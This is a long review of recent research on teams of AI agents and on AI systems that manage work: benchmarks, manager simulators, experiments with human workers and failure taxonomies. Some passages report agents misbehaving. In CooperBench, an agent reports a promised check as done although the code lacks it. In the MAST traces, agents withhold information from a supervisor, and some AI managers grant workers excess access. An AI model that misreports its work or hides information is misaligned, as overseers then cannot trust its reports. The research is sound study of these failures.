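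Both coefficients are less certain than the rule suggests. The 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the true crossing point could lie well above or below 45%. The −0.236 does not pass the stricter tests that Kim and colleagues use to account for having only six benchmarks and testing many terms at once. They still call this saturation their most robust finding, but the term that passes their tests is the single agent's success rate by itself, which mainly shows that tasks one agent finds easy are easy for teams too.

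Direct tests give the rule better support. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, it was right for 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs. Workbench is an exception, since a single agent succeeded on 63% of its tasks and decentralized teams still did a little better. The rule's direction is believable, but 45% shouldn't be treated as a fixed threshold.

### Errors multiplied 17 times

Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, decentralized teams by 7.8, hybrid teams by 5.1 and centralized teams by 4.4. These factors estimate how much extra work errors cause as they spread between agents, rather than how many answers were wrong. The estimates are based on the text that the agents produced along the way.

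Final failure rates differ far less. A single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks overall, centralized teams on 53.7%, and independent teams on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single agent's rate. Error amplification does not predict how well a team does once the regression controls for the other measurements.

The mechanism is still plausible. Suppose one worker on the quarterly report reads March's sales as February's. In an independent team, the combining step pastes the wrong figure into the file without checking it against anything. An orchestrator with access to the accounts may detect that the figure doesn't match them. In the experiment, central coordination helped most with omissions, where an agent fails to use something already established. These occurred in 15.8 to 25.2% of cases for single agents and in 8.3% for centralized teams. However, the independent teams were an unusually weak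 form of parallel work, since most developers who run several agents on one problem at least take a vote or keep the best attempt.

Kim and colleagues tested centralized teams that mixed stronger and weaker models on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with weak workers and a strong orchestrator. With Anthropic's models, strong workers with a weak orchestrator even beat a team of only strong models, by 42% to 32%. A strong orchestrator apparently couldn't make up for workers who missed things, at least when the job was finding facts.

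### How far the equation reaches

R² is the share of the variation in results that an equation explains, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The equation reached 0.373 on combinations not used to fit it. A much simpler version, with only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360, so the detailed measurements of messages, redundancy and overhead added very little.

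The equation was better at ranking the five arrangements, and picked the best one for 87% of the held-back combinations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for an equation that used only the model's ability. However, those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation did poorly when Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark and used the others to predict its success rates. The two programming benchmarks also used only 20 tasks per combination, so each result has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Kim and colleagues did not tune the prompts to a particular structure or model, and all the models date from 2025.

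An orchestrator could still use the general approach by trying a sample of the work with one agent, scoring the results, and forming a team only if the agent often fails and the work divides cleanly. That would replace one of a manager's judgment calls with a measurement, provided that somebody can score the sample.

### Harder problems and larger budgets

The case for teams looks stronger when the problems are very hard and the agents can think at length. Lattimer and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, a recent OpenAI model, on 23 of the hardest problems in ArXivMath, a collection of research-level mathematics. Independent agents solved 35% (about 8 problems), a team of four solved 57% (about 13), and an organization that worked in phases solved 78% (about 18). The gap between independent agents and the phased organization is large, but the team of four differed from each by only about five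 problems.

The phases are meant to deal with what Lattimer and colleagues call idea basins, in which a group of agents settles into one line of reasoning and stays there even if it leads nowhere. Collaboration makes this more likely, because an agent that reads another agent's promising argument tends to continue it, and language models tend to agree with what others tell them. The phased system therefore explores alternative lines of reasoning to keep the agents from all pursuing the same bad idea. A team then checks each promising answer to avoid accepting one that is plausible but wrong. The overall rates don't separate the effects of exploring and checking, so either could be responsible for most of the gain.

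*Barzilai-Borwein Fails Superlinear Convergence on an Open Set of Quadratics* (2026), a mathematics paper about an optimization method, includes instructions for an orchestrator on keeping agents spread across different approaches. The orchestrator may run up to 64 agents at once, but it must not tell most of them which approach it currently favours. It groups agents by the mathematical idea they are using, since two agents may describe the same idea in different words, and it moves some to neglected ideas when too many are working on one. A crowded approach gets more agents only if someone proposes a new mechanism for it. Agents exchange ideas only after each idea is developed enough to show its strengths and gaps, and any complete proof must then pass an audit.

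Agents that work separately can't use each other's discoveries. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of letting agents without assigned roles share notes and files in a common folder. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar problems, a team that communicated did as well as four times as many independent agents, and its advantage grew with team size. However, the agents solved few tasks, at most 8% in the main comparison.

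Park and colleagues found clearer gains on two problems with a running score. One is to write the smallest possible program that recognises handwritten digits. Four communicating agents got it down to 1,957 bytes, while the best result from an agent working alone was 3,160 bytes and the best human solution was 2,461. The other is to pack irregular shapes tightly. A team of four scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four independent agents and 0.894 for the previous record. A running score lets an agent see at once whether another agent's discovery is worth adopting. Park and colleagues warn that independent agents may do better when the budget is small or when progress is hard to measure.

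Mathematical proofs written for a computer to check provide even better feedback, because a proof checker accepts or rejects each piece regardless of who wrote it. Many agents can therefore add to one proof without having to trust one another. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem using general tools and a shared database. Dozens of agents had produced the first complete version in September. The run shows that a team far larger than the three or four agents in Kim's estimate can finish a job when the budget grows with the team, but it doesn't show what one agent could have done with the same resources.

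### Groupthink, contingency and superstition

Lattimer and colleagues take three ideas from research on human organizations and report that all three apply to AI agents. One is groupthink, a group's tendency to protect its agreement by ignoring doubts. Idea basins are one form of groupthink, but it also occurs when a member who has the right answer gives it up. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues studied teams that organize themselves freely and concluded that these teams hold back their expert members.

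One countermeasure is to assign an agent to defend minority views. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) describes team strategies found through search. In one, three agents first answer separately. One agent, acting as "Minority Evidence Adjudicator", then examines any claim that departs from the emerging consensus. The other two must confirm or challenge its verdict with evidence, and the team may not settle on an answer until it has adopted or refuted every dissenting claim that has scientific merit.

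Contingency theory holds that the best structure depends on the task. In a test called ProgramLab, Lattimer and colleagues had the same ten agents work either as one group or as separate teams. Which structure did better varied with the task, and the better one gained up to 13 points. This agrees with the finding that central orchestrators helped financial analysis and hurt command-line work.

*Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) examines when a team of agents benefits from a controller. Several agents first answered a question independently, then discussed it with or without a controller directing them. No type of controller was the most accurate everywhere. A controller helped only when the initial majority was often wrong, the team could correct it, and undirected discussion didn't already do so. For example, a controller only adds delay if three agents usually agree on the right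 revenue figure, and it won't help if none of them can read the accounts. Controllers are therefore useful in fewer cases than the popularity of central orchestrators might suggest.

Superstitious learning happens when an organization credits its success to something that didn't cause it. AI agents are vulnerable to this because many keep notes between tasks. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) followed agents that learned about a virtual world by writing notes in memory files, and found that some did worse after 30 hours than agents with no experience. One agent, Agent 7, wrote in its notes that it had to build towers by throwing blocks into place. When the researchers erased every mention of this belief, the agent built significantly taller towers. Erasing a correct technique from another agent's notes made that agent perform worse, so the notes were guiding behaviour in both cases.

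*The Trap of Trajectory* (2026) gives two reasons why such beliefs persist. A false lesson in a memory file remains available for every later task, whereas a mistake in ordinary reasoning disappears when the conversation ends. The agent's actions also produce the evidence it learns from next, so an agent that always throws its blocks never finds out what happens when it places them. A team that shares one memory could spread a false lesson to all its members, while agents with separate notes have a chance of contradicting one another.

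### Eight agents, or one with skills

Two studies from 2026 directly examine the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, November 2026) reports tests of teams of 1 to 32 agents that built web applications such as an online shop and a library system. The title refers to Fred Brooks's observation that adding people to a software project can slow it down. All the agents used the same version of the Chinese model Kimi K2, and the instructions stayed the same as the team grew.

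Wu and colleagues divided the total number of tokens by the number of agents. This average fell as the team grew, reached its lowest point at around eight agents in nearly all of the eight applications, and then rose. They call the lowest point the empirical optimum, but it isn't optimal for the customer, because total token use rose with every increase in team size. If one agent uses 100,000 tokens to build the shop and eight agents use 400,000, the bill quadruples even though the average per agent halves. The measure also leaves out the quality of the application and the time it took to build.

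The upturn beyond eight agents is more informative, because it suggests that each additional agent gives the others more to do. If any agent can message any other, going from eight agents to 32 raises the number of pairs that can talk from 28 to 496. Wu and colleagues tried to limit these conversations with a design they call the surgical team, also after Brooks, in which specialists communicate mostly through a coordinator. It matched other systems on quality and used about as many tokens, but it took longer.

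In January, *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (Li, 2026) had done the opposite, turning teams of agents into single agents with skills. A skill is a set of instructions for one kind of work, with a short description that tells the model when to use it. For example, a solver and a verifier become one agent that follows the solving instructions and then the verifying instructions in a single call to the model. On three benchmarks, this cut tokens by 54% and waiting time by 50% on average, while accuracy changed by between −2 and +4 points.

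These tests were too easy to show much. A team of agents using the small model GPT-4o-mini got 94% of the school mathematics problems right, which left little room to see a difference. Both arrangements scored 100% on programming, but that score only measured whether the code was syntactically valid. The more lasting contribution is the account of which teams one agent can replace. The agents' work must fit into a sequence, and they must all see the same history and use the same model. A writer and a critic who take turns meet these conditions if they share a history and a model, but parallel attempts, debates between opponents and agents with private information do not meet them.

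Li also found a limit to how many skills one agent can handle. With libraries of 5 to 200 skills, the model chose the right skill reliably until the library reached a certain size, then its accuracy dropped sharply. Similar descriptions caused much of the drop. An agent with separate skills for reconciling sales, accounts and refunds may pick the wrong one, even though each is clear by itself. Sorting the skills into categories, so that the agent first chooses a category and then a skill, restored much of the accuracy. A single agent with enough skills therefore needs some of the structure that a team would have.

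### Whether the findings conflict

The studies disagree mostly because they tested teams under different conditions. Li studied teams whose members worked in sequence and had no private information, so merging them into one agent removed the need for messages and lost very little. Kim's teams shared 4,800 tokens, while Park's digit-recognition runs used millions, so a 100-token message took up a significant share of Kim's limit but was trivial in Park's runs. Kim and Park also treated independent agents differently. Kim's software joined their outputs together, errors included, whereas Park credited the group with its best attempt. Communicating teams beat Park's stronger baseline on problems where an agent could measure its progress, which is better evidence for teams than beating Kim's.

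Some disagreement may remain about software. Cognition and Anthropic both run teams of coding agents, while Kim's results show teams doing slightly worse than single agents on SWE-bench Verified. But each of those tasks involves fixing a single fault in an existing program, which a capable agent can usually follow from beginning to end, and the budget left no room for a long review. The results may not apply to a project with hundreds of separate files.

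Whether better models will make teams unnecessary depends on how the tasks change. *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. Kim and colleagues summarise its result as benefits from teams that shrink as the underlying models improve, with the best single models often beating teams. This is what one would expect on a fixed set of tasks, because a better model fails less often and leaves other agents less to correct. But people don't keep giving better models the same tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol is far stronger than anything in Kim's experiment, and on problems where it failed two times out of three, team organization more than doubled its success rate. Stronger models probably shrink the benefit of a team on routine work and move it to problems that weaker models could not have attempted, alone or in a team.

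One reason to use several agents, however difficult the task, is that they know different things. *Global Coherence* (2026) includes a new analysis of 164 matched comparisons from TeamBench, a benchmark for teams with divided roles, in which removing the planner or the verifier lowered the pass rate by 11 to 14 points. This shows the value of a role within a team whose members have different information, but a single agent with all the information might have done as well. In another experiment in the paper, GPT-6 Sol had to choose among three options without seeing the fact that determined the right one. It was right in 12 to 17 of 40 cases, about as often as if it had guessed, and more reasoning didn't help. When the researchers added one authoritative sentence containing the missing fact, it was right in all 40.

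## How well do AI managers plan, assign and follow up work in tests?

Every team needs someone to decide which tasks to split, who gets each part and when to step in. Most tests of how well AI systems make these decisions use simulated offices, because a researcher can repeat the same project many times and change only the manager. Fewer experiments put an AI system in charge of real people, and in most of those it rates or pays them but doesn't plan their work.

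### A formal model of the manager's job

Masters and colleagues model management as a partially observable stochastic game. It is a game because the manager and the workers each choose their own actions and may want different things. It is stochastic because chance affects what happens next, such as how long a worker takes to finish a task. It is partially observable because each player sees only part of the situation, or state, which has five components in the model.

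| Part of the state | In the quarterly report | What the manager can see |
|---|---|---|
| G, the task graph | Reconciliation waits for the sales figures | All of it |
| W, the workers | One accountant, free from Tuesday | Who is available, and a summary of their skills |
| C, the messages | The accountant asks which currency to use | The message history |
| X, the outputs | A draft of the sales section | That it exists, but its content only on inspection |
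| U, the stakeholder's preferences | Speed matters more than polish | Possibly nothing, unless it asks |

At each step the players act, and the state changes with probabilities that depend on all their actions. The manager can inspect a task or its messages, assign a task to a worker, send a message, or change the task graph by adding, removing, splitting or linking tasks. Inspecting uses a step that could have gone to assigning work, so the manager has to judge how much it needs to know.

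The manager's reward depends on U, the weights that the stakeholder gives to aims such as speed, quality and cost. To measure how well a result fits them, Masters and colleagues multiply each aim's score by its weight and add up the products. Suppose the client gives speed a weight of 0.5, quality 0.3 and cost 0.2, and a draft scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 on them:

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.71

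If the client then decides that quality matters most, and the weights become 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the same draft scores only 0.56. A manager that doesn't detect the change will keep producing fast, rough drafts. The manager also has constraints. Hard constraints, such as keeping salaries secret, must always hold, while breaking a soft one reduces the manager's reward.

Workers may have their own rewards, and a worker rewarded only for finishing its own task quickly has little reason to mention that March is missing. In that case, Masters and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which no player could do better by changing only its own behaviour, and no change could help one player without hurting another. This equilibrium is an ideal, and their experiments only measure how well particular managers perform.

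### Manager Agent Gym

The simulator, Manager Agent Gym, contains 20 workflows, such as launching an airline route, applying for a banking licence and recalling a product worldwide. Each begins with a ready-made task graph and a team of AI workers and simulated human workers. Team members join and leave on a schedule. In the contract negotiation, for example, a lawyer joins about a quarter of the way through and a paralegal leaves later. In the standard pattern, the stakeholder's priority shifts from speed to quality and then to compliance.

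Masters and colleagues compared three managers, all running on GPT-5. The step-by-step manager reasoned about the task graph and chose each action from the full list. The second assigned every task to the most suitable worker at the start and did not intervene again. The third took actions that the simulator picked at random, with GPT-5 filling in the details. Each manager ran every workflow five times, with different random seeds and at most 100 actions per run.

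| Manager | Goal completion (0 to 1) | Constraint adherence (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Everything assigned at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |

Goal completion is scored on 10 to 25 deliverables per workflow, and critical deliverables earn more points. Constraint adherence is zero if the manager breaks any hard constraint, and otherwise falls with each soft constraint it breaks. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, judged the deliverables.

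### Why the more active manager delivered less

The step-by-step manager spent most of its time waiting for people. When a task needed a human worker, everything that depended on it stopped. An average run took 46.9 simulated hours. Assigning everything at once shortened the run in 16 of the 20 workflows, including by 82.9 hours in the marketing campaign. It helped most in workflows with a lot to carry out, such as airline launches and marketing campaigns, where it raised goal completion by 0.373 on average.

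The step-by-step manager completed 80% of the tasks in its graph but scored only 0.313 on goals, so waiting doesn't explain everything. Much of what it completed evidently wasn't what the stakeholder had asked for. A manager that keeps splitting and refining tasks can finish many small jobs without producing the few documents that are worth most of the points.

The same caution probably also helped with constraints. A manager that acts step by step can add a review, wait for a signature and hold back later work. In workflows built around documents and audits, it scored 0.579 on constraints, compared with 0.419 for a manager that assigned everything at the start. But the constraint score is a weak measure of good management, because a manager can earn much of it by doing very little. The random manager scored 0.432 without completing any of its tasks.

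Masters and colleagues conclude that a manager's interventions can sometimes do harm. That is fair for these runs, but the manager that assigned everything at the start worked from a task graph that someone else had drawn up. With a poor graph, or only a goal, it would have had no way to correct the plan. Results also varied a lot between workflows, with standard deviations of about 0.2 in goal completion for both managers.

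### What GPT-5 did differently from GPT-4.1

Masters and colleagues repeated the step-by-step runs with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model without GPT-5's training in extended reasoning. The two models assigned tasks at similar rates but otherwise managed very differently.

| Action, over all runs | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Assign a task | 2,594 | 2,882 |
| Split a task | 15 | 217 |
| Clarify a task's instructions | 36 | 281 |
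| Link a task to one it depends on | 9 | 234 |
| Send a message | 509 | 213 |
| Check status | 126 | 15 |
| Do nothing | 107 | 12 |

GPT-5 planned, while GPT-4.1 mostly sent messages and asked about progress. Planning helped GPT-5 score higher on goal completion in workflows such as data analysis and product launches, although its score rarely exceeded 0.6 or 0.7. The two models scored about the same on following constraints, meeting the stakeholder's preferences and communicating with the stakeholder.

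GPT-5 sent about two messages per run, which is very few for learning hidden preferences that change during the run. GPT-4.1 sent about five and did no better, so it may have been asking the wrong questions. Masters and colleagues suspect that training on problems with checkable answers improves planning but not attention to what a client wants. The comparison fits that explanation but can't establish it, because the models differ in many other ways.

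### What simulated workers and AI scoring leave out

The human workers in the Gym are simulated, and the simulator determines how long an approval takes, so the 46.9 hours depend partly on its settings. The simulated workers don't resent repeated changes of plan, do pointless tasks badly or look for other jobs, as real workers might. Real workers may also make up for a poor manager's mistakes by quietly fixing assignments that make no sense.

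The scoring has a similar gap. In the marketing workflow, the judge checks, among other things, whether a framework for tracking the brand exists, with its metrics defined and its methods outlined. A careful plan for a campaign that wouldn't interest any customers could pass. Even if the judge reads every document correctly, the Gym can show only that a manager got the right documents written, not that the airline route would have attracted passengers.

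### A newer test, with 2026 models

GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both date from 2025, so the Gym's scores are weak evidence of how well current managers perform. No one seems to have published a repeat with 2026 models. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a different test of twelve newer models, without simulated humans or an AI judge. The manager has to create its own workers, and a program checks each answer.

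The test has 41 scenarios from law, medicine, engineering, business and science, with 258 rounds of questions. The manager can read only text and part of the files, so it has to send images and recordings to a worker that can handle them. It also decides which tools and folders each worker gets. Every manager uses the same worker models, so a better score can't come from better workers. Between some rounds, new files arrive that change the right answers.

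Xiong and colleagues calculate the overall score as the share of rounds answered correctly, multiplied by the average of four management measures. These are whether the worker used the tools it received, whether it opened the files it received, whether read-only workers stayed read-only, and whether image and audio workers actually examined images and audio. Six of the twelve managers show the range:

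| Manager | Rounds correct | Share of granted files used | Overall score | Cost of the manager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 74.4% | 49.2% | 60.0% | $93 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 69.8% | 45.7% | 53.8% | $24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.6% | 47.5% | 51.0% | $43 |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.3% | 44.4% | 50.4% | $23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.9% | 46.3% | 46.4% | $1.70 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 34.5% | 11.7% | 15.3% | $0.80 |

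All but the weakest model nearly always picked the right kind of worker for an image or a recording. They were much worse at limiting access, and typically gave workers access to at least twice as many files as the workers opened. A worker with unnecessary access to a payroll folder could leak salaries. But the measure is somewhat harsh because it counts every unopened file as a mistake, and a manager that asks a worker to search a folder can't know beforehand which files will matter.

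Following up was a more serious weakness. In one scenario about a product launch, the manager acknowledged a correction in conversation but never added it to the finished document. Other managers relied on a written transcript with a wrong humidity reading when they should have sent a worker to check the original. Almost no manager got every round of a scenario right. With about six rounds per scenario and a 74% success rate per round, Claude Fable 5 would have completed about one scenario in six without a mistake if its errors had been independent. Its errors probably weren't independent, because Xiong and colleagues built traps of this kind into every scenario.

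Each model ran the test only once, and GPT-5.5 beat its predecessor GPT-5.4 by a single round, so small differences in the ranking mean little. The 74% can't be compared with the Gym's 0.313 because the tasks and scoring differ. The test shows that strong 2026 models can create and direct a team well enough to answer most individual questions, but still tend to lose track of changes over a longer job.

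### When the AI leads and calls on people

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct experiment with real people. In its system, the AI divides the work and calls on the person much as an agent calls a search tool, whereas most assistants wait for a person to divide the work and ask for help. The AI calls on the person when they have information it lacks, have the authority to make a decision, or are better at something the task needs, such as taste.

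The 32 participants each completed two similar tasks, one with the AI leading and one with an ordinary assistant, and half did the AI-led task first. Sixteen planned trips and sixteen outlined stories. They had 15 minutes per task. Both AIs ran on GPT-4o.

When the AI led, the accuracy of the travel plans rose from 72.7% to 86.7%, based on a script that checked requirements such as the budget and valid flight numbers. The stories' average score from an AI judge rose from 58.6 to 68.4. Twenty human raters also compared the stories, and those from AI-led sessions won 61% of their comparisons, against 37% for the others. Writers reported about 20% less mental effort when the AI led, while the drop for travel planners was too small to rule out chance.

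Participants said that managing the ordinary assistant was a burden, but some felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) similarly found that people have separate preferences about how much work an AI should do and who should have the final say.

Tang and colleagues attribute the gains to moving coordination from the person to the AI. Their leading version also had a profile of each participant and instructions to encourage people, use humour and explain itself, so some of the benefit may come from a better conversation. Each session also involved only one person, who was both the AI's worker and its client. When the AI asked whether comfort or cost mattered more, it was consulting that person as a client. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can ask people useful questions, but it doesn't test whether an AI can settle a dispute between two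 colleagues or get a reluctant worker to finish on time.

Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) describes a system in which an AI agent questions the client, splits the job, finds a suitable human expert and does most of the work itself. The expert also supervises the AI by checking its plan and repairing its drafts. Toloka, which sells the service, had practitioners write 94 realistic office tasks, then compared the system's results with those of freelancers from the hiring site Upwork and of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Human raters scored the outputs without knowing where they came from.

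| | Rated good | Median time | Median price | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendem | 74.5% | 16.4 hours | $32 | $69 |
| Upwork freelancers | 53.2% | 35.0 hours | $50 | $48 |
| ChatGPT Agent | 40.4% | 0.1 hours | Subscription | Subscription |

The typical task cost less with Tendem than with freelancers, but a few expensive tasks made Tendem's total for all 94 about 44% higher. The quality gap is large, but it doesn't isolate the effect of AI management, because Tendem's work went through several rounds of checking, while Toloka usually hired the cheapest acceptable freelancer and had no one review the work. A fairer test would give a human project manager the same experts and checks.

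Agents can already hire people without going through a company like Toloka. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes RentAHuman, a marketplace where an agent can search for people, post a paid task, accept an applicant, inspect evidence of the work and release the payment. The survey found no general protocol for recruiting, paying and checking human workers across institutions. It also reports that posted tasks included credential fraud and impersonation, so workers may need protection from an AI manager's instructions as much as the manager needs proof of their work.

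### When the AI rates and pays people

Larger randomized experiments have tested how people respond when an AI system assesses them. These experiments are more about evaluation than planning, but a manager who follows up on work usually has to do both, and workers' reactions affect how much work gets done.

People who imagine having an AI boss usually dislike the idea, while people who already work under one are often more positive, according to *Toward human-centered AI management* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2024). Neither group's opinion is a reliable guide, because people are poor at predicting their own feelings and employees may be afraid to complain. The paper therefore includes an experiment with 504 workers on Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, which found no significant difference between AI and human management in performance, motivation, sense of fairness or commitment.

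Effort did fall in a more recent experiment, but only for some people. In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks* (2026), Abel, Dawi and colleagues asked 1,491 volunteers to write messages raising money for a food bank. They told some that people would judge the messages and others that an AI would. Among volunteers who cared less about food shortages, those expecting an AI judge spent 36 to 40 seconds (12 to 14%) less on writing. Those who cared more wrote for just as long either way. Performance pay didn't remove the difference, and neither did telling volunteers that the AI would look for sympathetic and relatable writing. The main reason seems to be that the less concerned volunteers doubted an AI could recognise a good message. The effect on the quality of the messages was small and uncertain.

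Employees may trust an AI more when it works from figures, because they can check a sales total more easily than a judgement of how moving a piece of writing is. *Perceived Fairness of Human Managers Compared with Artificial Intelligence* (Qin, Jia and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment on structured, data-intensive evaluations, found that employees considered the AI fairer and more accurate than the average human manager. However, *Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback* (2026), a reposted field experiment from 2021, found that telling employees their feedback came from an AI offset the business value the feedback created, though less so for those who had been at the company longer.

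Workers sometimes accept AI managers that pay them less. In *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation*, Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) had 382 people make iron pickaxes in Minecraft. After each of three rounds, a manager rated the worker beginner, intermediate or advanced, which earned nothing, 20 cents or 50 cents. Human managers paid 29 cents a round on average, close to the 28 cents that workers' own ratings would have earned them. An AI manager based on rules written by people paid 18 cents, yet its workers felt no less fairly treated and were no less motivated. A harsher AI manager, trained on crowdworkers' ratings of gameplay videos, paid 11 cents, and its workers felt less fairly treated and were less motivated.

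Workers under a human manager saw a low rating as unfair, but this reaction was weaker under the rule-based system. Dong and colleagues call this a route to silent exploitation, since anger at unfair treatment normally limits how far an employer can exploit workers. The sessions lasted about 40 minutes and the workers couldn't talk to one another, so the finding may not hold in a workplace where people compare pay.

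In jobs where an AI system already assigns the work, interviews suggest that people also go along with it because departing from it causes problems. Participants in the 2026 interview study *From Tool to Agent* described following the system as the default, and one manager complained that when a worker ignores its output, "it breaks everything for everyone else". Workers wanted a way to challenge patterns in the system's decisions, such as one colleague repeatedly getting the worst assignments, because a single assignment rarely shows that anything is wrong.

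## Why do multi-agent systems fail?

A low score shows that a team of agents failed, but not whether the plan, the workers or the checking was at fault. To find the cause, someone has to read the trace, the full record of what each agent wrote and did. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) was the first systematic attempt to do this. It introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which sorts failures into 14 types.

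### Fourteen types of failure

Expert annotators read about 150 traces, developed the categories from what they found, and revised the definitions until different people labelled the same traces alike. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If two people would agree half the time by guessing, a kappa of 0.88 means they agree 94% of the time. A language model then applied the finished categories to all 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77, so the shares below are less certain than a kappa of 0.88 would suggest.

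| Group | Share of failures | Types |
|---|---|---|
| Specification and design | 44.2% | Repeating finished steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), departing from the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), stepping outside a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
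| Checking of results | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one trace from the design group, a user asked ChatDev, a framework whose agents play the roles in a software company, for the word game Wordle with a new five-letter word each day. The agents wrote a program that picked its words from a fixed list. The researchers then made the request more explicit and ruled out a fixed list, but the agents produced another one, along with new errors. Since the clearer request didn't help, Cemri and Pan blame the way the system turns a request into work for its agents.

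In a trace from the second group, a supervisor told a worker called the Phone Agent to log in to an account with an email address as the username. The Phone Agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, but it tried the email address anyway and didn't tell the supervisor about the requirement. The login failed, and the two went on exchanging failed attempts until the task failed, although a question from the supervisor or an explanation from the Phone Agent could have fixed the problem.

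In one failure from the third group, ChatDev wrote a chess program, and its reviewing agents approved it after superficial checks, such as whether the code compiled. The program broke down in use because no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. ChatDev had a review stage in the right place, so a diagram of the system would not have revealed the problem.

The shares changed slightly as the collection grew, but the order of the groups stayed the same. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives them as about 42%, 37% and 21%, apparently from an earlier version with about 200 traces.

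MAST's group names describe what went wrong but don't identify what would have prevented it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) takes MAST to show that 79% of failures come from specification and coordination and not from the limits of the underlying model. But an agent that repeats a finished step, or reasons correctly and then does something else, may do so because its model is weak. The only way to find out is to change the system or the model and see whether the failure stops.

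### Does organization matter as much as the model?

Cemri and Pan kept ChatDev's model, GPT-4o, but rewrote the agents' roles so that, for example, a subordinate agent could no longer end a discussion with its superior. ChatDev's success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 34.4%. A different change, which sent work back for review until the reviewing agent approved it, raised the rate from 25.0% to 40.6%. These percentages match 8, 11 and 13 programs out of 32, so the larger gain amounts to five extra programs.

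It is also unclear how much of that gain came from better checking, because Cemri and Pan describe the more successful repair in one place as a check against the user's overall objective and in another as a new structure for the team. In AG2, another framework, similar repairs improved results on mathematics problems by about five percentage points at most.

The researchers argue from results like these that agent teams need good organization as well as a strong model. They compare them to human organizations in which capable people fail together because the structure is flawed. The repairs improved results without changing the model, which supports the more modest claim that organization affects performance. They don't show whether organization or the model matters more, because nobody repeated the repairs with a stronger model, and about three programs in five still failed.

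*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of agents on 652 tasks in which each agent added a different feature to the same program. The features were compatible but usually required changes to overlapping code. Each agent worked in its own copy of the program and could send messages to the other, and the software merged their changes at the end. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, both models from 2025, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks. A single agent writing both features succeeded about twice as often.

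The same model did twice as well or half as well depending on how the work was organized. In a small follow-up with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four.

The agents spent up to a fifth of their actions on messages, which made conflicting edits less common but had no significant effect on success. The conflict rate was 29% when the first message included a plan and 52% when it didn't. The agents could agree on who would edit which lines, but they were much worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed which values their code should use, an example of the conflicting unstated decisions Yan warned about.

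Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42%, one agent had clearly announced its plan, but the other carried on as if that work would not exist. Another 32% involved broken commitments. In one case, an agent promised to add a check and later reported it done, but the merged program didn't contain it. Its partner couldn't test the claim because it couldn't see the first agent's copy of the code. The remaining 26% were breakdowns in communication, such as a direct question that got no answer. Better prompts helped only slightly.

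Part of this comes from the design of *CooperBench*, in which agents have to rely on what they tell each other. Many commercial systems instead let an orchestrator inspect work in progress, or let only one agent write.

Giving agents clearer roles may not be the most useful fix either. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 debates among agents using open-weight models, some very small, and analysed the 3,211 that lasted more than one round and ended in a wrong answer. They also used the same questions to compare set-ups that differed in only one respect. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made groups switch back and forth between answers less often but didn't reduce failures overall. Increasing the number of agents from three to seven didn't reduce failures overall either.

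Access to evidence had by far the largest effect. On questions that require facts from several documents, letting the agents look the documents up cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Agents can't learn a fact by debating if none of them has it. The result suggests that a developer with a failing team of agents should check what information they can access before changing who reports to whom.

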